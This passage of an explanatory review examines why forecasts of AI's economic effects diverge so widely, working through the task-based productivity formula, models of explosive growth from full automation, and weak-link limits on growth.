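# Why AI's effects on society are hard to predict: the limits of theory and evidence

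## What is being predicted, and what a prediction needs

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems already write software and answer customers' questions, and the companies that build them aim to build systems that could do most of the work people do. Economists, AI researchers and professional forecasters have tried to predict how such systems would affect output, jobs, wages and political power. *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) lists nine areas where economists still have to work out the consequences, including growth, income distribution, geoeconomics and the transition to transformative AI. Growth has drawn the most numerical predictions, and they differ widely.

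Tom Cunningham, an economist at METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, compares fourteen forecasts from 2023 to 2025 in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025). Twelve of them have AI adding less than 3 percentage points a year to growth. The lowest, from Daron Acemoglu of MIT, is 0.07 points; Goldman Sachs expects 1.5; Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek come to 2.8. The other two are much higher. Korinek and Donghyun Suh get 18 percent a year in a scenario where machines take over all work within twenty years, and GATE, a model from the research institute Epoch AI, gives 30 percent. Korinek co-wrote a forecast in each group because one paper estimated the effects of the generative AI of 2023 and the other the effects of full automation.

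For comparison, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) puts the typical medium-run baseline for US growth at 2.0 percent a year. Over ten years, an extra 0.07 percentage points of growth a year would leave an economy less than 1 percent larger than it would otherwise have been, while growth of 30 percent a year would make it almost fourteen times its starting size.

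Some entries in the table refer to output and others to productivity. The 18 and the 30 are total growth rates, while most of the others are additions to a baseline. The twelve low forecasts are also not all independent, because the Bank for International Settlements took its productivity figure from two earlier entries, and the European and IMF forecasts adapt Acemoglu's method. Accounting for all this would still leave a large gap between the low and high forecasts.

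People in the AI industry mostly give high forecasts for economic growth. OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* cites Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, for 10 to 15 percent a year and Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay "Situational Awareness" for 30 percent or more. On Epoch AI's podcast *AI in 2040*, one speaker forecast 10 percent growth by 2035 and expected economists to call that insanely high and AI people to call it insanely low. Forecasts about jobs are similarly split. Transformer's *Why no one can agree on what AI will do to jobs* contrasts Amodei's warning of 10 to 20 percent unemployment within one to five years with Goldman Sachs's expectation that unemployment will rise by about half a percentage point while workers adjust.

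In July 2026, people from both sides signed a joint statement organised by Brynjolfsson, Korinek, Cunningham and Ajay Agrawal. The first signatories included more than 200 economists and AI researchers, sixteen of them Nobel laureates, according to the organisers' release, *We Must Act Now* (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2026). Acemoglu signed, although Brynjolfsson had earlier told Fortune that many of Acemoglu's projections puzzled him (Lichtenberg, *'We are driving in the fog'*, 2026). The signatories say that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years" and that this could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time. They ask economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study the economics of such AI and to build institutions that steer it towards complementing people.

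The economists' statement on AI contains no forecast. Nearly 2,000 people signed it within days, and Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) attributed the broad support to wording that was "tight and vague". John Cochrane of the Hoover Institution objected that the signatories wanted policymakers to act before they had any idea what they were doing, and added that he was glad nobody had steered the development of the steam engine. Acemoglu replied that AI developers are already steering AI towards systems that displace people from meaningful work. Cochrane and the signatories agree that nobody can foresee AI's effects but disagree about what to do as a result, and the statement gives no estimate of the effects' size or timing that could settle the disagreement.

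### Transformative AI, productivity and diffusion

Transformative AI means AI that brings about an economic and social transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. The term goes back to the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, where Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, gave this definition and a more detailed one with three conditions, any one of which is enough. The first is that AI could do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that then drives such a transition. The second is that it could perform, at roughly human cost, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs or accounted for more than half of world wages. The third is that an AI-centred technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, could become the main driver of such a transition.

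The short definition is about AI's effects on the world, while the condition about jobs is only about its abilities. Karnofsky thought that AI meeting the detailed definition would quite likely meet the short one, but he added that neither strictly implies the other. The forecasters disagree about how far AI's abilities lead to effects on the world.

Open Philanthropy later found that most newcomers misread the historical comparison, partly because it sounds so similar to talk of a "4th industrial revolution". *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) also criticizes the comparison, on the grounds that it is far from obvious what change on the scale of the industrial revolution would amount to.

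A numerical threshold avoids some of this. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal call AI transformative if it raises the growth of total factor productivity to at least three to five times its historical rate. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per unit of combined labour and capital. Economists calculate its growth as a remainder:

TFP growth = output growth − α × capital growth − (1 − α) × labour growth

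Here α is the share of income that goes to owners of capital. If output and capital both grow by 3 percent, hours worked grow by 0.75 percent and α is one third, capital accounts for 1 percentage point of the growth and labour for half a point. The remaining 1.5 points are TFP growth, which added inputs do not explain.

The threshold of three to five times recent TFP growth is lower than it sounds. Euro-area TFP grew by about 0.5 percent a year over the past decade, according to a European Central Bank text that Cunningham quotes, so the threshold there would be 1.5 to 2.5 percent. Explosive growth usually means growth about ten times faster than today's, or about 30 percent a year for the world economy. An economy could meet the TFP threshold and still grow far more slowly than that. Any faults in the output statistics also affect measured TFP. In *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative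 AI"*, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek cite work by Diane Coyle and John Poquiz on what GDP leaves out, including free digital goods and quality improvements in personalised services.

Capability is what an AI system can do when tested. Diffusion is the spread of a technology through firms and society, including the changes in organisation, law and habit that this requires. A system that reads X-rays as well as a radiologist in tests has the capability, but it changes little in a hospital until someone has decided who signs the report and who is responsible for a missed tumour. Karger and colleagues point out that forecasting AI's economic effects unavoidably means forecasting both capability and diffusion, and that public debate tends to conflate the two.

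### From a test result to the national accounts

*The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI* (Cunningham, 2025) arranges the data that researchers collect into a chain of five kinds: capability, the effect on a worker's productivity (or "uplift"), adoption, use, and economic effects. A law firm that reviews contracts can serve as an example for each.

Capability data come from benchmarks, which are sets of test tasks. Cunningham's example is GDPval, a benchmark of economically valuable work. Suppose a system correctly reviews nine out of ten test contracts. The time a lawyer saves depends on whether her firm's contracts resemble the ones in the test, and on how long she takes to find the incorrect reviews. If she has to reread every contract, she may save no time. Predicting her productivity from the score requires a theory of how she divides her time between doing the work herself and checking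 the system's.

Researchers can also measure uplift directly, as Joel Becker and colleagues did in 2025 with experienced software developers. But even if a similar experiment found that an AI system halved the time needed for contract review, firms might not buy it. Their decision would depend on the price, clients' confidentiality rules and whether partners who bill by the hour would accept billing fewer hours. Adoption surveys count the firms that buy a system, but a firm that has paid for a licence may use it mostly for e-mail. Studies of conversations with the chatbots Claude and ChatGPT show what people use them for, but not how that use affects anyone's job.

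That last step depends most on economic theory. If a review takes half the hours and clients order as many as before, the firm needs half the lawyers' time. If the lower price doubles the orders, it needs the same amount of time as before, and if orders triple, it needs 50% more. The test scores, the experiment, the sales figures and the usage records could be identical in all three cases, because none of them measures how strongly demand responds to price. Economy-wide models give no firmer predictions. Karger and colleagues note that in the standard frameworks, rapid technological change has an indeterminate effect on employment in the short run and none in the long run.

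Even data on outcomes need interpretation. Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found falling employment among young US workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found a similar fall in Denmark but, as Karger and colleagues report, no strong link to whether the employer had adopted AI. Attributing the fall to AI requires an explanation of how AI caused it, and the Danish data count against the simplest explanation, that employers who adopt AI then employ fewer young workers.

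People get confused when they treat one link as a stand-in for another. Lichtenberg reports that Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, compared five measures of how "exposed" an occupation is to AI. Two are based on what workers do with Claude and with Microsoft Copilot. The others are based on experts' judgement of which skills AI could replace, ChatGPT's own ratings of its usefulness, and mentions of AI skills in job advertisements. Slok found that the theoretical measures are systematically higher than the ones based on use, and that all five disagree most about the jobs people worry about most, such as telemarketers, tax preparers and writers. Forecasters who start from "exposure" are therefore already making an assumption about diffusion, often without noticing.

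Cunningham complains that researchers put far more effort into collecting data than into working out how each link should move. He compares this to gathering COVID samples without working on how epidemics spread. In his words, "If we don't have an explicit theory then we're using an implicit theory." Even someone who sticks to the facts and extends the current trend is assuming something about what drives it.

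### Data from old systems, theory from an old economy

Forecasters can use data or theory, and transformative AI makes both less reliable. The data describe the AI systems that existed when they were collected. Using them to predict the effects of much stronger systems requires a theory of what stays constant as the systems improve. Economics has such theories, but economists developed them and fitted them to data in a world where only people decided, worked and consumed. We would want data from an economy with transformative AI to know whether these theories still hold there, but none exist yet.

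On the data side, the weakness is external validity, or whether a result found in one setting holds in another. An accurate timing of the drive to a new job on a Sunday morning is no use for predicting the same drive on Monday at eight. Acemoglu argues that the early AI experiments covered tasks that are easy to learn and where success is clear, while much of the later effect has to come from tasks that depend on context, so he lowers his estimate. Cunningham sees an error in the other direction, because Acemoglu's forecast, like the one by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, effectively assumes that AI will not improve. Both points seem right, so the early results could overstate or understate the later effect.

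Theory has its own problem, known as the Lucas critique. Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that relations estimated under one policy can fail under another, because people change their behaviour when the rules change. For example, a baker occasionally halves the price of bread at six in the evening and sells forty extra loaves each time. When she starts doing it every day, the extra sales shrink within weeks because customers who used to pay full price at noon have learned to wait. The forty extra sales depended on the discount being a surprise. This differs from the worry about external validity, which is that the new setting differs from the old one, because the baker's own change of policy undid the pattern she was relying on.

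Lucas was writing about government policy, but his reasoning also applies to changes in technology. Past automation destroyed some jobs and, over time, created others, and the calmer forecasts rely on that record. This happened partly because displaced workers could learn the new jobs and firms needed them to. Korinek told Transformer that intelligent machines could also learn the new jobs and do them more efficiently, which would leave people "nothing to switch to". If he is right, the old relation between automation and employment held only while machines could not learn the new jobs.

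The usual remedy is to build models on things that do not shift with policy, mainly people's preferences and the available technology. This works less well for transformative AI because AI changes the available technology.

One way to make progress despite the dispute over AI's future capabilities is to assume a level of capability and predict what follows. Agrawal and colleagues describe a conference in September 2025 where they asked economists to take transformative AI as given and think through the consequences for their own fields. The results are conditional forecasts, which predict one thing on the assumption that another happens. This approach doesn't test the theories used to infer the consequences from the assumption.

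### Unknown values and unknown models

Some of the spread in Cunningham's table comes from people using the same model with different inputs. Aghion and Bunel use Acemoglu's formula but read the evidence on its inputs differently, and they get a median of 0.68 points a year, about ten times his figure. This uncertainty about parameters can be large, but the researchers know what they disagree about, and a good study of one input would bring their answers closer together.

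GATE differs from both of them in structure. In GATE, investment in computing power makes AI more capable, more capable AI automates more work, and the extra output pays for more investment. Acemoglu's formula has no such loop. It adds up a one-off saving on a given set of tasks, so no choice of inputs will make it produce growth that keeps accelerating. This is model uncertainty, a dispute over which model describes the world, and better input values for either one would not settle it.

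Published ranges seldom include model uncertainty, the chance that the model itself is wrong. Aghion and Bunel's range of 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points, based on comparisons with earlier technologies, reflects how much the answer varies with the technology chosen, but not the chance that no earlier technology is a good guide. GATE's lead author, Ege Erdil, does not personally expect 30 percent growth over the next ten years, although his model produces it with reasonable inputs. He thinks that kind of growth would take longer, and he explicitly mentions model uncertainty.

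Averaging the predictions of different models does not help much either. Someone who gives even odds to a model that predicts 0.1 points and one that predicts 30 gets an average of about 15, which is inconsistent with both models. A forecast can therefore look moderate because it averages two extremes. Cunningham points out that the smooth forecasts on the prediction site Metaculus could come from people who expect dramatic effects but are unsure when, or who disagree with one another.

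Cunningham has argued that people disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they disagree about how fast capabilities will advance. Karger and colleagues tested this by giving economists, AI company staff and other experts the same descriptions of AI progress and asking for economic forecasts under each. Most of the experts' disagreement about the long run remained, because they held different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy. The two findings can be reconciled. Published forecasts often differ because they are based on different assumptions about AI capabilities, as in Korinek's two papers, whereas the survey held those assumptions fixed and so revealed the remaining disagreement about economic effects. If the survey is right, forecasters could agree on how capable AI will be in 2030 and still disagree widely about what it will do to the economy by 2050.

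## The task formula and its inputs

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, and Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, make their forecasts by multiplying the same four quantities. A reader with a calculator can repeat both forecasts and see which inputs produce the tenfold gap between them.

Both papers use a task-based model, which treats the economy as a set of tasks that people or machines carry out. They use Hulten's theorem to get from single tasks to the whole economy. Under this theorem, if one part of production gets slightly cheaper, productivity in the whole economy rises by the percentage saving times that part's share of GDP. For example, if firms spend the equivalent of 1 percent of GDP on office cleaning and a new machine makes cleaning 10 percent cheaper, productivity rises by 0.1 percent.

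The theorem holds because firms in competitive markets have already divided their spending so that moving a dollar from one task to another would gain them nothing. When one task gets a little cheaper they may rearrange their work, but for a small change the rearranging adds next to nothing to the money they save directly. For AI this gives:

TFP gain = share of GDP in affected tasks × average cost saving

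Each of the two factors has two parts. AI affects a task only if it is able to do the task and if using it pays. The saving applies to wages and not to the buildings and machines that the task also needs, so it has to be multiplied by labour's share of the cost. The full formula is:

TFP gain = share of GDP in exposed tasks × share of those worth automating × labour cost saving × labour share

With Acemoglu's inputs, tasks that AI could do account for $200 of every $1,000 of GDP. Using AI is profitable for 23 percent of those, or $46. Wages make up 53.5 percent of the $46, or $24.60, and AI saves 27 percent of these wages, or $6.60. The gain is 0.66 percent over ten years, or about 0.07 percentage points a year. With Aghion and Bunel's inputs, AI could do $600 worth of tasks, and using it is profitable for $300 worth. Wages make up $171 of that, and AI saves $68 of them, for a gain of 6.8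 percent over ten years.

The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* lists these inputs side by side. It adds three sets from *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), one each for modest, substantial and extreme change up to 2030.

| | Exposed share | Worth automating | Labour cost saving | Labour share | TFP gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
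| Acemoglu | 20% | 23% | 27% | 53.5% | 0.66% in ten years |
| Aghion and Bunel | 60% | 50% | 40% | 57% | 6.8% in ten years |
| Korinek and colleagues (modest / substantial / extreme) | 20 / 30 / 50% | 20 / 40 / 60% | 0.30 / 0.45 / 0.80 (logarithm) | 60% | 0.7 / 3.1 / 13.4% in six years |

The last row uses slightly different definitions. The second input is the share of all instances of a task, such as all contract reviews, that people hand to AI or do with its help. The third is the fall in the logarithm of unit cost. A fall of 0.30 means the same money buys 35 percent more of the task, and 0.80 means it buys 123 percent more.

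Aghion and Bunel's exposed share is 3 times Acemoglu's, which accounts for 47 percent of the gap between their estimates. The gap is measured on a logarithmic scale so that the contributions of the four inputs add up to the whole. Their share worth automating is 2.2 times his and accounts for 33 percent of the gap, their cost saving is 1.5 times his and accounts for 17 percent, and their labour share is 1.07 times his and accounts for 3 percent. If Acemoglu changed only his exposed share, to 60 percent, his estimated ten-year gain would rise from 0.66 to 2 percent.

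### Where the four numbers come from

Acemoglu's exposed share comes from Eloundou and colleagues, who in 2023 rated how much of each work task a language model could do. Aghion and Bunel cite that study and a similar one by Gmyrek and colleagues, who put the share at 18.5 percent in advanced countries. But their main estimate uses a figure of about 60 percent for the United States from Pizzinelli and colleagues, who rated the abilities that jobs require instead of the tasks. Aghion and Bunel treat this share of tasks as roughly equal to a share of GDP, which is reasonable only if the exposed tasks don't cluster in a few sectors.

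Economists who start from the same ratings can differ by a factor of two. Arnon (2025), in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, uses the ratings by Eloundou and colleagues and gets 40 percent where Acemoglu got 20. The ratings put each task in one of five categories, and in the middle category AI could do 50 to 90 percent of the task. Eloundou and colleagues also scored the categories 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 to make comparisons easier. According to Arnon, Acemoglu took the middle score of 0.5 to mean that AI could do 50 percent of the task, and he dropped the whole category because he counted only tasks where AI could do more than half.

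Arnon keeps the middle category with a weight of 0.7 and raises the weight of the next one from 0.75 to 0.95. His reading of the middle category follows the original definition, so it seems better. If he also counted tasks where AI could do less than half, the exposed share would be 48 percent. With an exposed share of 40 percent, Acemoglu's forecast would double to a still small 1.3 percent over ten years.

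The estimate of the share worth automating comes from a single study of computer vision, the kind of AI that interprets images. Svanberg and colleagues chose this field because it offered better information on costs. They found that at current costs US firms would gain from using AI in only 23 percent of the tasks that involve vision. Acemoglu applies this figure to generative AI. Aghion and Bunel object that costs will fall and that generative AI may differ from computer vision. They assume that computing gets 22 percent cheaper each year, in line with an estimate for recent years, which raises the share worth automating to about 50 percent within ten years. If costs halved every year, it would reach about 80 percent. But they take the 50 percent from projections in the same study, so their objection about computer vision applies to their own figure too.

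For the cost saving, Acemoglu averages two studies from 2023. Noy and Zhang gave people ChatGPT-3.5 for basic professional writing and found a gain of 40 percent. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a gain of 14 percent among customer-service staff at one US firm. The average is 27 percent. Aghion and Bunel add a study by Peng and colleagues, in which programmers writing JavaScript with GitHub Copilot were 56 percent faster. Acemoglu had left that study out because its task was too narrowly defined. Aghion and Bunel also use 25 percent for the customer-service staff, because the gain grew in the months after the AI assistant arrived. Their average of the three studies is 40 percent.

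The savings figure for a whole economy over a decade therefore comes from one job at one company, one kind of writing and, for Aghion and Bunel, one programming task. Arnon has a longer list of seven studies with an average gain of around 25 percent, but two of them don't measure savings in labour cost. In one, help from an algorithm with writing applications made job seekers 8 percent more likely to be hired, and in the other, an AI interviewer raised the number of people who started a job by 17 percent. Treating productivity gains as savings also introduces a smaller error, since someone who gets 25 percent more done per hour needs only 20 percent less time for the same work.

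The labour share matters least. Aghion and Bunel found no other study of it and say they kept Acemoglu's value of 57 percent, although the Stone Center lists 53.5 percent for him. Acemoglu probably revised the value. With 57 percent, his other inputs give 0.71 percent, the figure in the abstract that Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) quoted when his paper first came out.

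Aghion and Bunel get 0.07 points a year with the lowest plausible value for every input, and 1.24 with the highest. They call 0.68 their median estimate, but it uses an exposed share near the top of its range and a cost saving at the top of its range. The middle of each range would give 0.43 points a year.

The inputs also depend on one another, which simple multiplication doesn't account for. A broad definition of exposure, like the one behind the 60 percent, presumably includes many tasks where AI helps only a little. The savings estimates come from tasks that researchers picked because AI looked useful for them, so applying those savings to the full 60 percent probably overstates the gain. The narrower definition behind Acemoglu's 20 percent fits the savings studies better, even if he left out a category that belonged in it.

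More detailed calculations have so far stayed within Aghion and Bunel's range. Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026), in *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*, project the gains separately for 65 US industries and estimate up to 0.9 points a year. An earlier OECD study, *Miracle or Myth?*, accounts for likely adoption rates and how industries supply one another, and has a main range of 0.25 to 0.6 points.

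### Large changes, better systems and new products

Hulten's theorem is exact only for very small changes, because it uses each task's share of spending from before the change. Suppose people spend 10 percent of their money on a task and AI halves its price. If they buy the same amount, they save 5 percent. They now spend $5 of every $95 on the task, so halving its price again saves only 2.6 percent, while the old share would imply another 5 percent. If the lower price leads people to buy much more of it, the share may hold steady or grow, in which case the second halving is worth at least as much as the first.

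This makes little difference to the gains in the table. Multiplying Korinek and colleagues' four inputs for extreme change gives 14.4 percent, while their full model, in which the shares adjust, gives 13.4 percent.

The formula's approximation is inaccurate for full automation. If AI could do every task in the economy at no cost, the first three inputs would be 100 percent, and with a labour share of 57 percent the formula would give a gain of 57 percent. If costs fell by 57 percent, however, the same resources would produce 2.3 times as much, not 1.57 times. Even this larger gain is only 8.8 percent a year over ten years, compared with 30 percent in GATE, which includes an investment loop.

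The yearly figures can also mislead, because forecasters get them by dividing a one-off gain by ten. Growth returns to about its old rate once every firm that would benefit has adopted the technology. Arnon shows this by adding a fifth factor for adoption, based on the spread of earlier technologies such as cloud computing. In his projection, AI adds 0.01 percentage points to TFP growth in 2025, about 0.2 points at the peak in 2032 and less than 0.04 points in the long run. TFP and GDP are 1.5 percent higher by 2035 and 3.7 percent higher by 2075 than they would be without AI.

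Cunningham objects that both forecasts assume no progress in AI. This is fully true of Acemoglu's forecast, while Aghion and Bunel let AI get cheaper but not better at its work. Better systems would change at least the first three inputs, because AI could do more tasks, more of them would be worth automating, and each would save more. The gains would also continue after a firm automates a task. If the firm switches on the day the machine becomes as cheap as the worker, it saves nothing that day, but it saves money in later years as the machine keeps getting cheaper.

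Forecasters can add such progress to the formula themselves. Arnon lets the labour cost saving grow from 25 to 40 percent over the coming decades. But the studies he lists support only the 25 percent figure, and the 40 percent figure is an assumption about systems that nobody had tested.

The formula leaves out other gains entirely. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, begins with four channels through which Acemoglu says AI could raise productivity. His number covers only the first two, automating more tasks and helping workers with the tasks they keep. Since the formula counts only savings on wages, it misses any improvement in tasks that machines already do. Korinek and colleagues also leave out this kind of improvement, which they call potentially important.

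The formula also leaves out new products. The economist Tyler Cowen, quoted in Hindustan Times' *Meet the world's top AI-pilled economists*, argues that Acemoglu's gains come out small because "it is assumed AI will not be doing new things". For example, a small hotel that has never employed an interpreter might now use an app to talk with its guests in forty languages. Because the hotel used to spend nothing on interpreting, the formula multiplies the benefit by zero. Arnon acknowledges that his projection leaves out new products, new tasks and changes in quality.

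Cowen is right about the formula, but nobody knows how large the gains it leaves out are. Acemoglu warns that some new tasks could have negative social value, such as designing algorithms that manipulate people online. Firms that sell such services would add to GDP while making people worse off. So new products could raise GDP above his forecast without benefiting people more than he expects.

AI could also speed up research, which might matter more than all the other omissions. Acemoglu leaves this out because he thinks large scientific advances from AI are unlikely within his ten-year limit. Aghion and Bunel also leave it out, but say their estimate may therefore be a lower bound. They think AI that helps produce ideas could raise the growth rate permanently, though they find the timing highly uncertain. An AI system can suggest millions of new materials, for example, but scientists still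 have to test them in experiments.

Acemoglu's choice has some support for short periods. Korinek and colleagues find that, even under extreme change, faster research adds well under 1 percent to labour productivity by 2030, because research still depends on physical work. They think this is probably a lower bound, since their model omits some of the ways research and automation could speed each other up.

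The ten-year limit is open to dispute. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) lists the right time frame for predictions as one of three non-technical questions that divide people who expect AI to transform society from people who doubt it. A shorter period makes it easier to justify leaving out research, but the ten-year limit does less to answer Cunningham, because ten years is long enough for AI systems to improve a great deal.

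The formula works well for estimating how much a given AI system would add to productivity if firms used it wherever it was profitable, because researchers could measure all four inputs for that system. It is also a useful check on big claims about existing AI. With Acemoglu's other inputs, even cutting labour costs to zero in every task worth automating would raise productivity by only 2.5 percent, so anyone who expects 10 percent from the same systems has to argue that AI can profitably do far more of the economy's work. For systems that do not exist yet, forecasters have to guess the inputs. They also need a different model if those systems can do research or most of the work in the economy.

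## Growth models of full automation

Investment today can increase the number of machines but not the number of workers. A bakery that doubles its ovens and keeps its three bakers makes more bread, but less than twice as much. If AI and robots could do the bakers' work, the owner could buy them along with the ovens, and doubling both would double the bread. The argument for explosive growth starts from this change, which the task formula leaves out.

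Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) examine the argument and nine objections to it in *Explosive growth from AI automation*. They call growth explosive if world output in one year exceeds its previous peak by more than 30 percent.

### Investment that buys workers and ideas

Their main model describes output as:

output = A × K^β

K stands for everything that investment can buy, which now includes AI workers. A is productivity, and β measures how strongly output responds when K grows. Part of the output pays for research, R, which raises A:

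growth rate of A ∝ R^λ ÷ A^φ

A high φ means new ideas quickly get harder to find, and λ measures how much research speeds up when spending on it rises. Growth accelerates if λ/φ + β is greater than 1.

Under full automation β should be close to 1, because an exact copy of every factory, office and worker should produce as much as the original. Erdil and Besiroglu use an existing estimate of how quickly ideas get harder to find, which puts λ/φ at about 0.32. Doubling research spending then eventually raises productivity by 25 percent, and a β of only 0.68 is enough for growth to accelerate. With β near 1, doubling all inputs, including research, multiplies output by about 2.5, and the extra output can be invested in more machines, AI workers and research. Today investment cannot buy workers, so β is closer to capital's share of income, about a third. This makes β + λ/φ about 0.65, which is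 below 1, so the same model predicts no acceleration.

Growth of this kind is called hyperbolic. If output first doubles in 10 years and each later doubling takes four fifths as long as the one before (8 years, then 6.4, and so on), the formula reaches infinite output after 50 years. Real output can't become infinite, so something the model leaves out, such as energy or land, must eventually stop the acceleration. Erdil and Besiroglu accept this and ask whether growth would reach 30 percent first. If fixed inputs such as land account for less than about a third of production, β stays above 0.68 and growth still accelerates. But this assumes their share is constant. If machines are poor substitutes for land, land's share rises as machines multiply, and β falls.

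Erdil and Besiroglu also get explosive growth from a simpler model with no new ideas at all, provided AI workers are cheap. Growth then exceeds 30 percent a year if:

cost of one AI worker ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000

Here, s is the share of output that the economy invests. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate the cost of an AI worker from the amount of computation a human brain performs and the price of AI chips in 2023, and get about $15,000. The economy would then have to invest 20 percent of its output, which is normal for Western countries. But estimates of the brain's computation vary widely. With one at the high end, an AI worker would cost ten times as much, and the economy would have to invest everything it produces. The $15,000 also doesn't include a body. Industrial robots cost around $100,000 each, and if every AI worker needed one, the required investment would be 83 percent of output. Erdil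 and Besiroglu expect both chips and robots to get cheaper, with chip prices halving about every two and a half years.

They estimate about even odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100. They advise against high confidence because the prediction applies growth models far outside the conditions where anyone has seen them work.

### From computing power to output

The bakery's owner could buy AI bakers only once someone had developed them, and Erdil and Besiroglu's equations do not explain when that happens. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) includes AI development in its investment loop. Spending on chips, data centres and research increases "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. More effective compute lets AI do a larger share of tasks and provides more digital workers for each task it can do.

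The model includes costs of expanding too quickly, and users can add a fixed input such as land. They can also choose whether displaced workers move smoothly to the remaining tasks or leave the workforce for good. The 30 percent growth in Cunningham's table comes from this model.

Some simplifications in *GATE* probably raise its growth figures. A single planner chooses how much to invest to maximize the total value of consumption over time and, in the basic version, knows how AI will develop. Real investors don't know this, and their rivals get part of the benefit of their research. Epoch AI offers optional settings for both problems and expects each to reduce investment. The model also ignores shortages of training data. But it leaves out all productivity growth unrelated to AI, which lowers its figures.

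Korinek and Suh's 2024 paper, the source of the forecast of 18 percent a year, takes a similar approach. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) list it with GATE and with Erdil and Besiroglu's paper among works that raise the possibility of explosive growth from automating both production and research. They object that these works show what could happen in theory but don't measure how automation has affected growth so far.

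### Weak links

In a hospital, machines that analyse blood 100 times faster are little help if nurses still draw blood at the same speed. Drawing blood is a weak link, a necessary task that AI does not speed up, so it limits total output. How much it limits output depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one input can make up for a shortage of another.

Suppose the economy consists of two equally weighted halves, and AI makes one of them 100 times more productive. Output rises by this factor:

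(½ × 100^r + ½)^(1/r), where r = 1 − 1/σ

With σ = 0.5, r is −1 and the sum in brackets is 0.505, so output rises to 1.98 times its original level. As σ approaches 1, this multiple approaches the square root of 100, which is 10.

| Elasticity σ | One half 100 times more productive | One half infinitely productive | Both halves 100 times more productive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.35 | 1.35 | 100 |
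| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2 | 100 |
| 1 | 10 | no limit | 100 |
| 2 | 30 | no limit | 100 |

If the elasticity of substitution between the two halves is below 1, further progress in the half that AI has already improved soon adds almost nothing to output. If it is above 1, people can largely do without the slow half. The elasticity no longer matters if AI improves both halves equally, so a model in which the slowest tasks severely limit output can still produce explosive growth once every task is automated.

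Jones and Tonetti set the elasticity of substitution, σ, at 0.3. Software makes up about 2 percent of US GDP, and with this elasticity an infinite supply of it would raise GDP by less than 1 percent. Infinite productivity in all cognitive work, which they assume accounts for a third of GDP, would raise GDP by less than a fifth. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports a similar figure, 19 percent, from a later essay by Jones.

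The result for cognitive work seems too low, because the calculation keeps the output of all other tasks fixed, which assumes that the lawyers and programmers whom AI replaces produce nothing afterwards. If they moved to the remaining human tasks and did them as well as the people already there, the same formula would give a gain of about 48 percent. Many would not be as good at nursing or roofing, so the true gain at this elasticity is probably between the two figures.

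Erdil and Besiroglu let inputs freed by automation move to other tasks, which explains much of the difference between their results and Jones and Tonetti's. A later revision of *Explosive growth from AI automation* considers an economy where AI does 90 percent of tasks at almost no cost. With σ = 0.5, output rises 100-fold if all the freed inputs move to the remaining 10 percent of tasks, but only 10-fold if none do. With σ = 0.3 and no movement, it rises 2.7-fold. If automation takes ten years, output grows by about 58, 26 and 10 percent a year in these three cases, and only the first exceeds the 30 percent threshold. Weak links can therefore prevent explosive growth even if AI takes over 90 percent of tasks within a decade, although 10 percent growth would still be far above normal.

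### Automation since 1950 and two simulated futures

Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT to estimate how quickly machines have taken over tasks. They asked it to list tasks that an industry has needed throughout the period studied, such as fitting windscreens in car factories, and to judge how automated each one was at different dates. By these estimates, machines did a third of the tasks in US private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023.

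They combine this with official productivity data and find that, in private business, machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs. In the computer industry, the difference was at least 9.5 points. If firms had stopped giving new tasks to machines in 1950, at least 87 percent of the productivity growth since then would have been lost. Better machines alone would have added little, because people would still have been doing the other two thirds of the tasks.

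These results depend heavily on ChatGPT's estimate of how fast automation happened. If automation was half as fast, the lower bound for private business falls from 3.6 points to 0.1. In their January 2026 draft, Jones and Tonetti called this estimate the key "weak link" in their results. The March draft still relies on it, although they plan to repeat the estimation many times to check its consistency.

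The model of future growth adds a feedback loop in which output pays for research, research improves machines, and better machines take over more tasks in both production and research. If machines keep improving at the pace of private business as a whole, growth rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than they would be without the acceleration. If machines everywhere improve as fast as in the computer industry, growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income in the model then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

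The numbers are still changing. The January draft put the slow path's gain in 2060 at 19 percent. Jones's May slides, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), show growth on the fast path rising to 13 percent. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) dates that figure to 2040.

Whether growth explodes depends on how strongly it feeds on itself. Jones and Tonetti approximate this as:

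(human improvement + automation rate ÷ (1 − σ)) ÷ growth rate of output

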